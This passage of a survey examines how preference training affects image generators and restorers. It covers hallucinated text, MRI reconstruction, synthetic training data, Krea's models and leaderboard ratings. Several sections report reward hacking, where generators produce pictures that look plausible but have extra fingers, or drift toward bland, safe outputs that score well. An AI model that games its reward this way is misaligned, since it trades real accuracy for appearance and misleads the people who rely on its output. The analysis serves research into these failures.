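Training on appearance alone raised MUSIQ by 4 points but increased the squared error by about 80%. Training on fidelity alone lowered MUSIQ and reduced the error. Both runs used the same generator and method, so the choice of score caused the difference. The same procedure improves accuracy when accuracy determines which picture wins, so preference optimisation itself isn't the problem.

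The combined target improved all eight scores on both DRealSR and RealSR, but it improved appearance much less than the appearance-only version did. DP2O-SR also combined both kinds of score, but it left PSNR and SSIM out of the reward, which may partly explain why its Stable Diffusion version lost fidelity and DSPO didn't.

Human annotators preferred DSPO's pictures to the untuned generator's 73.6% of the time on DRealSR and 75.6% on RealSR. They were asked which picture they preferred given the damaged one, so this also measures appeal more than accuracy. Cai and colleagues support their claim that DSPO reduces hallucination with automatic scores and selected pictures. They don't count invented details before and after training.

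### Reading text after enhancement

Invented detail is easy to count in text, because each word is either right or wrong. In *TGSR*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restored 847 real photographs containing text and ran a text-recognition program on the results. They report precision (the share of the words the program read that were correct) and recall (the share of the words in the photograph that it read correctly).

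Recall and precision can also be used to calculate the number of right and wrong readings. SeeSR, a diffusion-based program, had a recall of 37.75% and a precision of 54.94%. For every 100 words in the photographs, the recognition program therefore read about 69 words (37.75 / 0.5494), of which about 38 were right and 31 wrong.

| Restoration | MUSIQ | Precision | Right readings | Wrong readings |
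|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain enlargement (bicubic) | 24.1 | 68.8% | 22 | 10 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 58.6 | 58.9% | 30 | 21 |
| PASD | 57.0 | 59.8% | 40 | 27 |
| SeeSR | 67.1 | 54.9% | 38 | 31 |
| SUPIR | 59.6 | 44.9% | 37 | 45 |
| TeReDiff | 62.4 | 53.2% | 42 | 37 |
| TeReDiff with TGSR | 67.2 | 70.9% | 42 | 17 |

SeeSR produced about 16 more correct readings than plain enlargement, and 21 more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. The extra correct words may help someone searching a photo album for a restaurant's name, but a misread license plate could identify the wrong car owner. With SUPIR, most of the words the program read were wrong.

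Better-looking output sometimes had more accurate text. SeeSR had a higher MUSIQ score than SUPIR and made fewer errors. The programs differ in many ways besides how their output looks, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. It does show that a large gain in apparent quality can come with many more false words.

In Hu and colleagues' training data, 76.7% of 271,226 text crops restored by PASD were labelled "hallucinated". That label covers any crop that a vision-language model did not read correctly, including crops where it reported no recognisable text, so the figure includes words that stayed illegible as well as invented ones. The share also depends on the type of artificial damage, and rose to 86% when they used a type that PASD was not trained on.

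#### Leaving doubtful words blurred

TGSR is a way to reduce these errors. At each denoising step, a detector marks text that the generator is probably getting wrong. TGSR then moves those areas closer to a restoration from a non-generative network, while the generator enhances everything else. Doubtful words stay blurred, so readers can see that they are uncertain.

With TeReDiff, this cut wrong readings from 37 to 17 per 100 words and barely changed the number of right ones. Applying the same treatment to all text, without trying to identify the errors, also raised precision but reduced right readings from 42 to 38. For the smallest quarter of words, precision rose from 15.0% to 36.5%, so nearly two thirds of the readings were still wrong.

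TGSR also raised TeReDiff's MUSIQ score, but that gain isn't independent evidence of better pictures, because the method directly optimises MUSIQ during sampling. Without that part, MUSIQ fell from 62.4 to 61.4, and precision was still about 71%. The loss of apparent quality was much smaller than the gain in correct text.

#### When restoration keeps the answer

In their work on restoration for recognition, Liu and colleagues proved that processing an image cannot lower the error rate of the best possible reader. They also proved that the rate stays the same only if no output could come from both an input that favours one answer and one that favours the other.

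A program restoring a blurred digit that is either 6 or 8 meets this condition if it always draws the more probable digit. An ideal reader is then wrong exactly as often with the restored digit as with the blur. A program that picks the digit at random according to the probabilities breaks the condition, because it may draw a crisp 6 from a blur that was more probably an 8. Preference training could also break it. If viewers find an 8 more attractive than a 6 and training makes the program draw 8 in every doubtful case, the restored digit no longer shows which digit was more probable.

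The same problem occurs with faces. If a small, blurred photo could equally be of either of two brothers and the program turns it into a sharp picture of one, a neighbour who knows both would confidently name the wrong brother half the time.

### Medical scans

An MRI scanner takes many measurements over several minutes. A program can shorten the scan by reconstructing the picture from only some of them, and researchers can test it by discarding measurements from a full scan. They can also test how useful the picture is by asking people who read scans to make a diagnosis from it as well as rate it.

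The 2020 fastMRI challenge is an early example with brain scans. In *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021) had radiologists judge the best entries, partly on how well they showed disease. The same team came first with the radiologists and on SSIM, a measure of fidelity. Yet some entries contained false structures, including a blood vessel that was not there. The radiologists ranked the images but did not make diagnoses that the organisers could check, so the challenge can't show how often such structures would have misled them.

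In *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3 T* (Recht, Zbontar and colleagues, 2020), six readers examined ordinary and accelerated scans of 108 patients. All six rated the accelerated scans as better in quality. Their findings hardly changed, and swapping one kind of scan for the other would have produced conflicting opinions at most 4% of the time for any feature. The study doesn't show that the higher perceived quality made the diagnoses more accurate.

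Neither study tests preference training, because the developers trained these systems to match full scans. Both studies also predate most diffusion-based reconstruction, which can produce more convincing false detail. A generator tuned on radiologists' preferences could instead remove real detail. Suppose readers find 90 of 100 small lesions in the original scans, and the tuned generator removes noise, which readers like, but also erases ten of the lesions. If readers still find 90% of the remaining 90, they find 81, nine fewer than before, though they might rate the images higher.

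Some false details, such as a slightly wrong texture in healthy muscle, may not affect any decision. Researchers can use a reader study to distinguish these from false details that do affect decisions only if they score the diagnoses against something independent of the reconstructed image, such as surgery or a biopsy.

### Generated pictures as training data

Researchers also train image classifiers on generated pictures, which gives another test of the pictures' usefulness. If the pictures represent the real world well, a classifier trained on them should recognise real photographs. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025.

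Each generator made 500 pictures for each of 200 categories, such as goldfish, school bus and broom, using only the category name as the prompt. The researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 classifier on each generator's pictures, then tested it on real photographs and on new pictures from the same generator.

| Source of training pictures | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own pictures |
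|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux Dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest generator gave the best training data and the newest gave the worst, although the decline in between was uneven. The last column rules out poor training as the cause, because the classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures learned to recognise them almost perfectly. The pictures were too unlike real photographs for that to help. The researchers found the same trend for locating and outlining objects.

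A classifier trained on real photographs usually identified the individual pictures correctly, which suggests they were mostly recognisable. The collections were weaker. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured their density, which counts how many generated pictures lie close to real ones, and their coverage, the share of real photographs with at least one generated picture nearby. If a generator draws 500 similar goldfish in the centre of a plain background, density can be high while coverage is low. Many of the weaker training sets had this pattern. Others were low on both measures, which suggests they had moved away from real photographs altogether.

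#### What longer prompts change

The newer generators did much better with detailed prompts. The researchers had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, then generated new pictures from those descriptions. Accuracy rose most for the generators that had done badly with category names. These generators can therefore draw varied scenes, but they don't do so by default. The descriptions came from real photographs, which someone who needs synthetic data may not have.

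Longer prompts barely improved texture, which the researchers tested with a classifier that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Part of the problem comes from the compressed format in which these generators work. Compressing and decompressing real photographs lowered accuracy on fine detail from 51.6% to about 38%. The loss was almost the same with Stable Diffusion 1.5's compression as with Flux's, so compression can't explain why the newer generators did worse.

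#### Whether preference training is responsible

Adamkiewicz and colleagues say the newer generators have collapsed to a narrow range of attractive pictures. Preference training plausibly contributed, since it reduced the variety of FLUX's output in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But the 13 generators also differ in training data, captions, size and design. Faster "turbo" versions, which use only a few denoising steps, did especially badly, and using so few steps may by itself reduce variety.

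The study also didn't have people rate the pictures. Its charts compare usefulness as training data with GenEval and CLIPScore, which measure how well a picture matches its prompt. When prompts were short, generators that followed them more closely tended to produce worse training data. It is reasonable to assume that newer pictures also look better, but the study doesn't measure how closely appearance and usefulness are related.

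To separate this cause from the others, researchers could train one classifier on pictures a generator made before preference training and another on pictures it made afterwards from the same prompts. The second classifier could do better if the untuned generator draws many malformed school buses, because preference training could correct the buses even as it makes them more alike.

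## Deployed systems: developers' reports, public votes and customers

Outsiders can seldom compare a commercial image generator before and after its preference training, because companies usually release only the finished version. But they can see that many generators from different companies tend to produce waxy skin, heavily blurred backgrounds and bland compositions, which users call the "AI look". Krea, an image and video tool company, has published more than most companies about trying to get rid of this look. Its accounts describe what the team noticed at each stage of training, but they include few measurements, and Krea sells the resulting models.

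### FLUX.1 Krea and the case against mixing tastes

In July 2025, Krea and Black Forest Labs, the developer of the FLUX generators, released FLUX.1 Krea, a version of FLUX meant to avoid the AI look. According to LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, which summarises Krea's explanation, the team wanted a starting point without a fixed style and thought that most open models had already been fine-tuned too much. Black Forest Labs supplied flux-dev-raw, a pretrained network whose pictures ranged from crude to beautiful and, in Krea's view, did not have the AI look.

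The team first fine-tuned this network on hand-picked images and some good images from Krea-1, its earlier model. It then applied a preference-optimization method called TPO, often in several rounds, using choices by annotators who knew the current model's strengths and weaknesses. Fewer than a million examples were enough for good results.

Krea's lead researcher tried training a small classifier to tell AI-generated pictures from others and using its output as a reward, but found that fine-tuning directly on good photorealistic images was more reliable. Mao and colleagues had more success with a similar idea, perhaps because they kept retraining their classifier as the generator changed.

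Krea also selected annotators' preferences that fit one artistic direction. The team argues that mixing tastes does harm when training for aesthetics. If one person loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model trained on both sets of choices may satisfy neither. The team accepts that large and varied data help with text, anatomy and prompt faithfulness, where there is a right answer.

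Some made-up numbers show how a compromise can win votes without being anyone's favourite. Suppose pictures range from very plain (−2) to very ornate (+2). Half of the judges like −2 best and half like +2 best, and a judge's liking falls by 0.1 times the squared distance from the favourite. When a picture at 0 competes with one at +2, judges who love ornate pictures choose the one at 0 only 40% of the time, but judges who love plain ones choose it 77% of the time. Overall it wins

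½ · 0.40 + ½ · 0.77 = 58.5%

of comparisons, and it beats the plain picture by the same margin. If a generator originally makes all three pictures equally often, training to the optimum at β = 0.1 makes the compromise about 94% of its output.

The compromise wins here because judges' dislike grows faster than the distance from their favourite. If dislike grew in proportion to distance, all three pictures would tie. Whether mixed tastes produce bland pictures therefore depends on how dislike grows with distance, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't specify.

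Krea's evidence is its own experience with public preference datasets. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) reports that mixed preferences led to simple symmetric compositions, softened textures and a narrower range of colour. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* gives much the same list. But public datasets differ from Krea's in other ways too. Many of their pictures came from older generators, and their judges did not know the weaknesses of the model being trained. Krea may have done better because its annotators were more careful rather than because they shared the same taste.

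Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model beat earlier open generators in human preference tests and did about as well as FLUX1.1 [pro], a closed model. If that is right, a generator can win comparisons without the AI look. In Guo and colleagues' independent test, FLUX.1 Krea [dev] followed requests for "ugly" pictures more often than Flux Dev did.

Krea describes post-training as deliberately narrowing the range of outputs towards what the team likes, so FLUX.1 Krea replaced one default style with another rather than becoming neutral. The new style doesn't make the model especially accurate, and the published accounts include no count of its anatomical errors or comparison with Flux Dev's. Krea has since retired the model from its own service.

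### Krea 2: pushing down both pictures

Krea trained its next generator from scratch. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues (June 2026), describes a two-part preference stage. The team first trained on a large set of automatically generated pairs, most of which included a picture from the model being trained. It then trained only on choices made in-house by people who knew the model's quirks.

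Lee and colleagues found that standard direct preference optimization (DPO) often made both the preferred and the rejected picture less likely, with the rejected one's probability falling faster. The method is usually described in a way that suggests the preferred picture should become more likely.

The DPO formula allows this because it depends only on the gap

ln(p(A)/p_ref(A)) − ln(p(B)/p_ref(B))

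where A is the preferred picture and B the rejected one. Suppose training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. The gap is ln(2) − ln(½) = ln(4). If training instead halves the probability of A and cuts that of B to an eighth, the gap is ln(½) − ln(⅛), which is also ln(4). DPO treats the two outcomes as equally good. In the second, however, the probability that both pictures lost has to go to other pictures, which no judge has compared.

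This isn't always harmful. If both pictures in a pair are worse than what the generator usually makes, it should make both less often. But Lee and colleagues say the drift carried the model away from what it had learned in pretraining, and that high-frequency artifacts appeared late in training. Their variant, STPO, changes the DPO formula and adds a second loss to limit the drift. The report doesn't give the new formula or compare artifacts with and without it.

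Zhang and colleagues had suggested that methods such as ReFL and DRaFT produce high-frequency noise because they use the scorer's gradient. DPO doesn't use this gradient, so Krea's experience suggests that this kind of noise has more than one cause.

#### Four rewards

After the preference stage, Krea used group-based reinforcement learning with four rewards:

- An aesthetic reward, trained on pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, does most of the work.
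- A prompt-following reward breaks each prompt into requirements that a judging model can check separately.
- A text reward measures how well the picture renders written words.
- An artifact reward looks for structural errors.

Lee and colleagues say they added the artifact reward because optimising only for aesthetics and prompt-following could lead to reward hacking, producing pictures that "appear plausible at first glance" but contain extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. General-purpose vision-language models often failed to detect these errors, even though people found them obvious.

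Hong and colleagues reached almost the same diagnosis as Krea with Janus-Pro, a very different generator, and also responded with an artifact scorer. The problem is less likely to be peculiar to a small research model, since a company also met it while building a product. Krea doesn't report how often the errors occurred before or after it added the reward, so its account is better evidence for the diagnosis than for the reward's effectiveness.

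To save computation, the team also removed prompts for which all the pictures in a group scored about the same. This should also remove some of the cases in which the usual group formula magnifies tiny differences in style.

#### ByteDance's Seedream

ByteDance used a similar sequence for Seedream 3.0 in 2025. It fine-tuned the generator on images with varied aesthetic captions, then trained it against a reward model built on a vision-language model. Krea's lead researcher said the post-training of FLUX.1 Krea was quite similar to that of Seedream 2.0 and 3.0. If two companies can use similar methods and aim for different looks, the choice of pictures and judges probably matters more than the choice of algorithm.

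The newest version, Seedream 5.0 Pro, came out on 8 July 2026, and the 2025 recipe may no longer apply to it. Krea offers it to customers. In its launch article, reproduced in Releasebot's *Krea Release Notes*, Krea praises Seedream for style consistency and "cinematic scenes with extravagant detail", and promises "a finished look from the start". Krea still uses polish as a selling point, even though it built two generators to avoid it.

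### How public votes become ratings

Public leaderboards collect the same kind of judgement as preference datasets. Visitors see two pictures made from the same prompt, without the generators' names, and choose one. A common way to turn these choices into ratings uses the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Some leaderboards fit all the votes together, while others update the ratings after every vote. In the second case, the winner gains K · (1 − P) points, where P is its predicted probability of winning, and the loser drops by the same amount. With K = 32, the winner of a vote between two equally rated generators gains 16 points.

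The rating doesn't record why a generator won. Suppose generator A wins 60% of votes against B only because its pictures are more vivid. A will lead by about 70 points. Now suppose their styles are the same, but 20% of B's pictures and only 5% of A's contain a structural error. If voters reject a picture when they notice an error in it and not in the other, and otherwise choose at random, A will still lead, but because it makes fewer errors.

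| Difference between A and B | A's share of votes | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| A is more vivid | 60.0% | 70 |
| A makes fewer errors, and voters notice every one | 57.5% | 53 |
| A makes fewer errors, and voters notice 30% of them | 52.3% | 16 |

In this example, cutting errors by three quarters raises a generator's score less than a moderately popular style does, even if voters are perfectly attentive. If they are hurried, it hardly raises the score. After 1,000 votes between the two generators, the standard error of the gap in scores is about 11 points, so a 16-point lead could easily be chance. A developer who wants to rank higher on the leaderboard would gain more by working on style.

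The numbers are invented, and an actual leaderboard could behave differently if errors were more common or voters looked longer. Its operator could test for a bias towards style by adding a measured feature, such as saturation, to the formula for the log-odds:

ln(odds that A wins) = r_A − r_B + γ · (s_A − s_B)

Here s is the saturation of each picture and γ is fitted to the votes. If γ is positive, voters tend to choose the more saturated picture. The adjusted ratings r compare generators as if their pictures were equally saturated. Chatbot leaderboards have adjusted for the length and formatting of answers in a similar way. For pictures, accuracy would be harder to measure than saturation, because someone has to find the errors before the formula can be used to estimate their effect on votes.

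Lee and colleagues say that Krea 2 ranks in the top ten for text-to-image generation on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and second among models from independent labs. Together with the preference tests for FLUX.1 Krea, this suggests that voters don't insist on the usual look. But a voter sees only one picture from each generator at a time, so the vote can't measure variety across many pictures, which is what Krea 2's developers most wanted.

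### What customers accept

Customers have more reason than voters to care about accuracy, because they have to deal with the consequences of errors in the picture. Most of the available evidence on customers' reactions comes from companies with a commercial interest.

*Do Shoppers Trust AI-Generated Product Images?* describes a survey by the retail-technology company Stylitics in which 71% of shoppers couldn't tell whether an image was real or AI-generated. Yet shoppers quickly lost confidence when buttons, wrinkles or fabric texture looked wrong, and 59% wanted clear labels. So an image that looks like a real photograph can still be unsuitable for selling a product. Shoppers use details like buttons and fabric to decide whether to buy, and those are small areas that a scorer working at low resolution may hardly detect.

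The survey also leaves out the most costly error. Shoppers can notice an impossible buttonhole, but they can't tell that a plausible collar differs from the one on the actual shirt until the parcel arrives. To measure this error, a retailer would have to compare returns for the same product sold with photographs and with generated pictures.

Advertising is more forgiving of inaccurate images. The newsletter *Why AI Ad Images Win Until They Don't* describes a working paper based on more than 16 billion ad impressions and over 100 million clicks from the advertising company Taboola, a click rate of roughly 0.6%. According to the newsletter, the study confirms that AI-generated ad images beat human-made ones, but its details undercut the simple version of that claim. Click rates mostly measure whether a picture caught someone's eye, which is close to what a quick preference judgement measures,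 and they are weak evidence of whether the picture was correct.

Fortune (2026) reports that AI-generated 3D models make up one in six uploads to the marketplace CGTrader, but only 2.6% of sales and about 1.1% of revenue. If "one in six" refers to everything on sale, an AI-generated model sold between a seventh and an eighth as often as a human-made one. The average sale of an AI-generated model also brought in less than half as much as the average sale of a human-made one.

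Architects and game designers buy these 3D models to build on, so a good preview picture isn't enough. A chair that looks good could be useless in a game if its surfaces are badly joined. But CGTrader's figures don't show that buyers rejected AI-generated models because of their errors. The models may be newer, have fewer reviews or duplicate what is already on sale. The figures also cover 3D objects, not generated photographs.

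Customers who dislike AI-generated menus, as in KSL's report, may object that the food looks slightly wrong, which fits the finding that slightly imperfect food was the most unsettling. Or they may object that the picture doesn't show the dish the kitchen serves. Preference training can address the first objection by fixing flaws such as rubbery lettuce. It can't address the second without information about the real dish, and making a burger look more appetising may make the picture less accurate.

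#### Editing a real product

Krea's team has suggested that restaurants use generators differently, by turning phone pictures of their actual dishes into professional-looking ones that still represent the menu accurately. Because the generator starts from a real photo, someone can check the result against it.

Krea 3, released on 15 October 2026, is an editing model for this kind of work. Krea's technical report covers its architecture, training and data. In the launch announcement, as Releasebot reproduces it, Krea promises that the model can put a product in a new scene while keeping its label and logo unchanged. An early customer, the photo-editing company Pixelcut, says the lighting looks like a professional photographer's work and the pictures stay true to the product.

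The announcement's comparison with Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 covers time and price but not how often each model changes a label. That would be easy to count by running text recognition on the product before and after an edit. Krea is more candid in its own guide to ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.5, which says that clothing and props hold up fairly reliably but small text and fine logo details remain weak points.

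Preference training could also teach an image-editing model to make errors that a buyer would not see. Suppose a jar has a dull brown label, and judges tend to prefer an edit that warms the brown slightly. If they see only the two edited pictures, they would reward the wrong colour. Judges need to see the original and be told that changing the product counts as an error, however good it looks.

### Other explanations for the "AI look"

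Waxy skin and a blurred background do not by themselves show that preference training caused them. The best evidence that it did comes from the FLUX models. Krea says flux-dev-raw did not have the AI look, whereas its lead researcher describes plastic-looking skin as the biggest complaint about the finished FLUX.1 models. If flux-dev-raw is essentially an early stage of Flux Dev, as its name suggests, the look appeared after pretraining.

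Post-training includes both fine-tuning on selected pictures and preference training, so either could still be the cause. The claim about flux-dev-raw also rests on the judgement of a team that had already decided what was wrong with the finished models.

In Krea 2, by contrast, high saturation and texture problems appeared before any preference training began. Lee and colleagues say that these problems were common in earlier versions of the model, and that fine-tuning on a small set of highly aesthetic images helped to correct them.

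#### Training pictures and captions

Developers who filter their training images by aesthetic score can introduce the look long before post-training. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor, for example, gives higher scores to images with soft textures and blurred backgrounds. AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026), based on a talk by Krea's Sangwu Lee, uses the example of a picture from an old low-resolution television screen, which a quality filter would probably reject even though some users want that style. Krea 2's developers used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor images, but its early versions were still oversaturated, so heavy aesthetic filtering can't be the only cause.

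Captions can create a default style even when the images are fine and no human preference is involved. Krea's captioning model described paintings but repeatedly failed to mention that they hung in frames on white walls. When users asked for a painting, the generator then drew one hanging on a wall. The same could happen with blurred backgrounds in portraits, though Krea doesn't report this. If the training captions say "a woman in a park" and never mention that the park is out of focus, the generator will learn to blur the park by default.

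AI-generated training images can pass on the style of the generator that made them. Lee and colleagues report that even a small proportion of these images biased the model's output, which they attribute to the images being easier to learn. They tried to remove all of them from the pretraining data with a small classifier that Lee calls only somewhat reliable. Yet the developers of FLUX.1 Krea fine-tuned it on pictures from Krea-1 and said this made training more stable. Generated images may pass on whatever style they have, which need not be the AI look.

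#### Guidance and compression

High classifier-free guidance can oversaturate images by itself, so it might explain the colours of Krea 2's early versions, but the report doesn't give the guidance setting the team used when it looked at those versions.

The effects of guidance and preference training are also hard to separate. Krea ran its reinforcement learning without guidance, and Lee and colleagues found that this quickly made unguided pictures look much more like guided ones. Training had built part of guidance's effect into the generator, as one would expect if people prefer guided pictures, which Pick-a-Pic's users did. Someone who then turns guidance on may apply part of that effect twice.

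Compression can contribute to smooth skin, because pores and fine hairs are among the details most easily lost. Lee and colleagues rejected one highly compressed format after finding that it put a hard limit on fine detail. But compression doesn't cause centered faces or blurred backgrounds. It also doesn't easily explain the difference between Flux Dev and FLUX.1 Krea, which share an architecture and so probably use the same compression.

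#### What users ask for

Some of the AI look comes from generators following their prompts. The launch article for Seedream 5.0 Pro includes a sample prompt for a vibrant editorial portrait with "shallow depth of field" and "dramatic studio lighting". A picture with a blurred background and glossy light follows that prompt correctly. Anyone who collects examples of the AI look from the internet also needs the prompts, or they will attribute to the generator a style that users requested.

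Many services also rewrite short prompts before the generator receives them. Krea 2 uses a language model for this, and Lee and colleagues warn that such a model can learn a "single safe, high-reward house style". To prevent this, they added a reward for visual differences between pictures in a group. When they gradually reduced that reward, the variety quickly collapsed. In this case, training on image scores did cause the sameness, but the problem was in the model that rewrites the prompts, so retraining the image generator wouldn't fix it.

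#### Playing safe

A demand for fewer errors can produce bland pictures too. In his talk, Lee contrasts Krea 2 with slower and more reliable systems such as Nano Banana Pro. For the prompt "burning skull", his slide shows four varied pictures from Krea 2 and four similar orange skulls from OpenAI's generator. He chose the example to promote his own model, and eight pictures are weak evidence. He suggests that avoiding errors leads to blandness because the most reliable way to draw a person without mistakes is to draw an average-looking one in the centre of the frame.

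An image generator can avoid errors by producing close portraits with blurred backgrounds, which show no hands or shop signs to get wrong. Similarly, a video generator can avoid deformed limbs by showing little movement. An artifact reward like the ones Krea and Hong's team used could therefore encourage the AI look even if it scores artifacts correctly, unless the developers also check that the generator can still draw a crowded street in focus.
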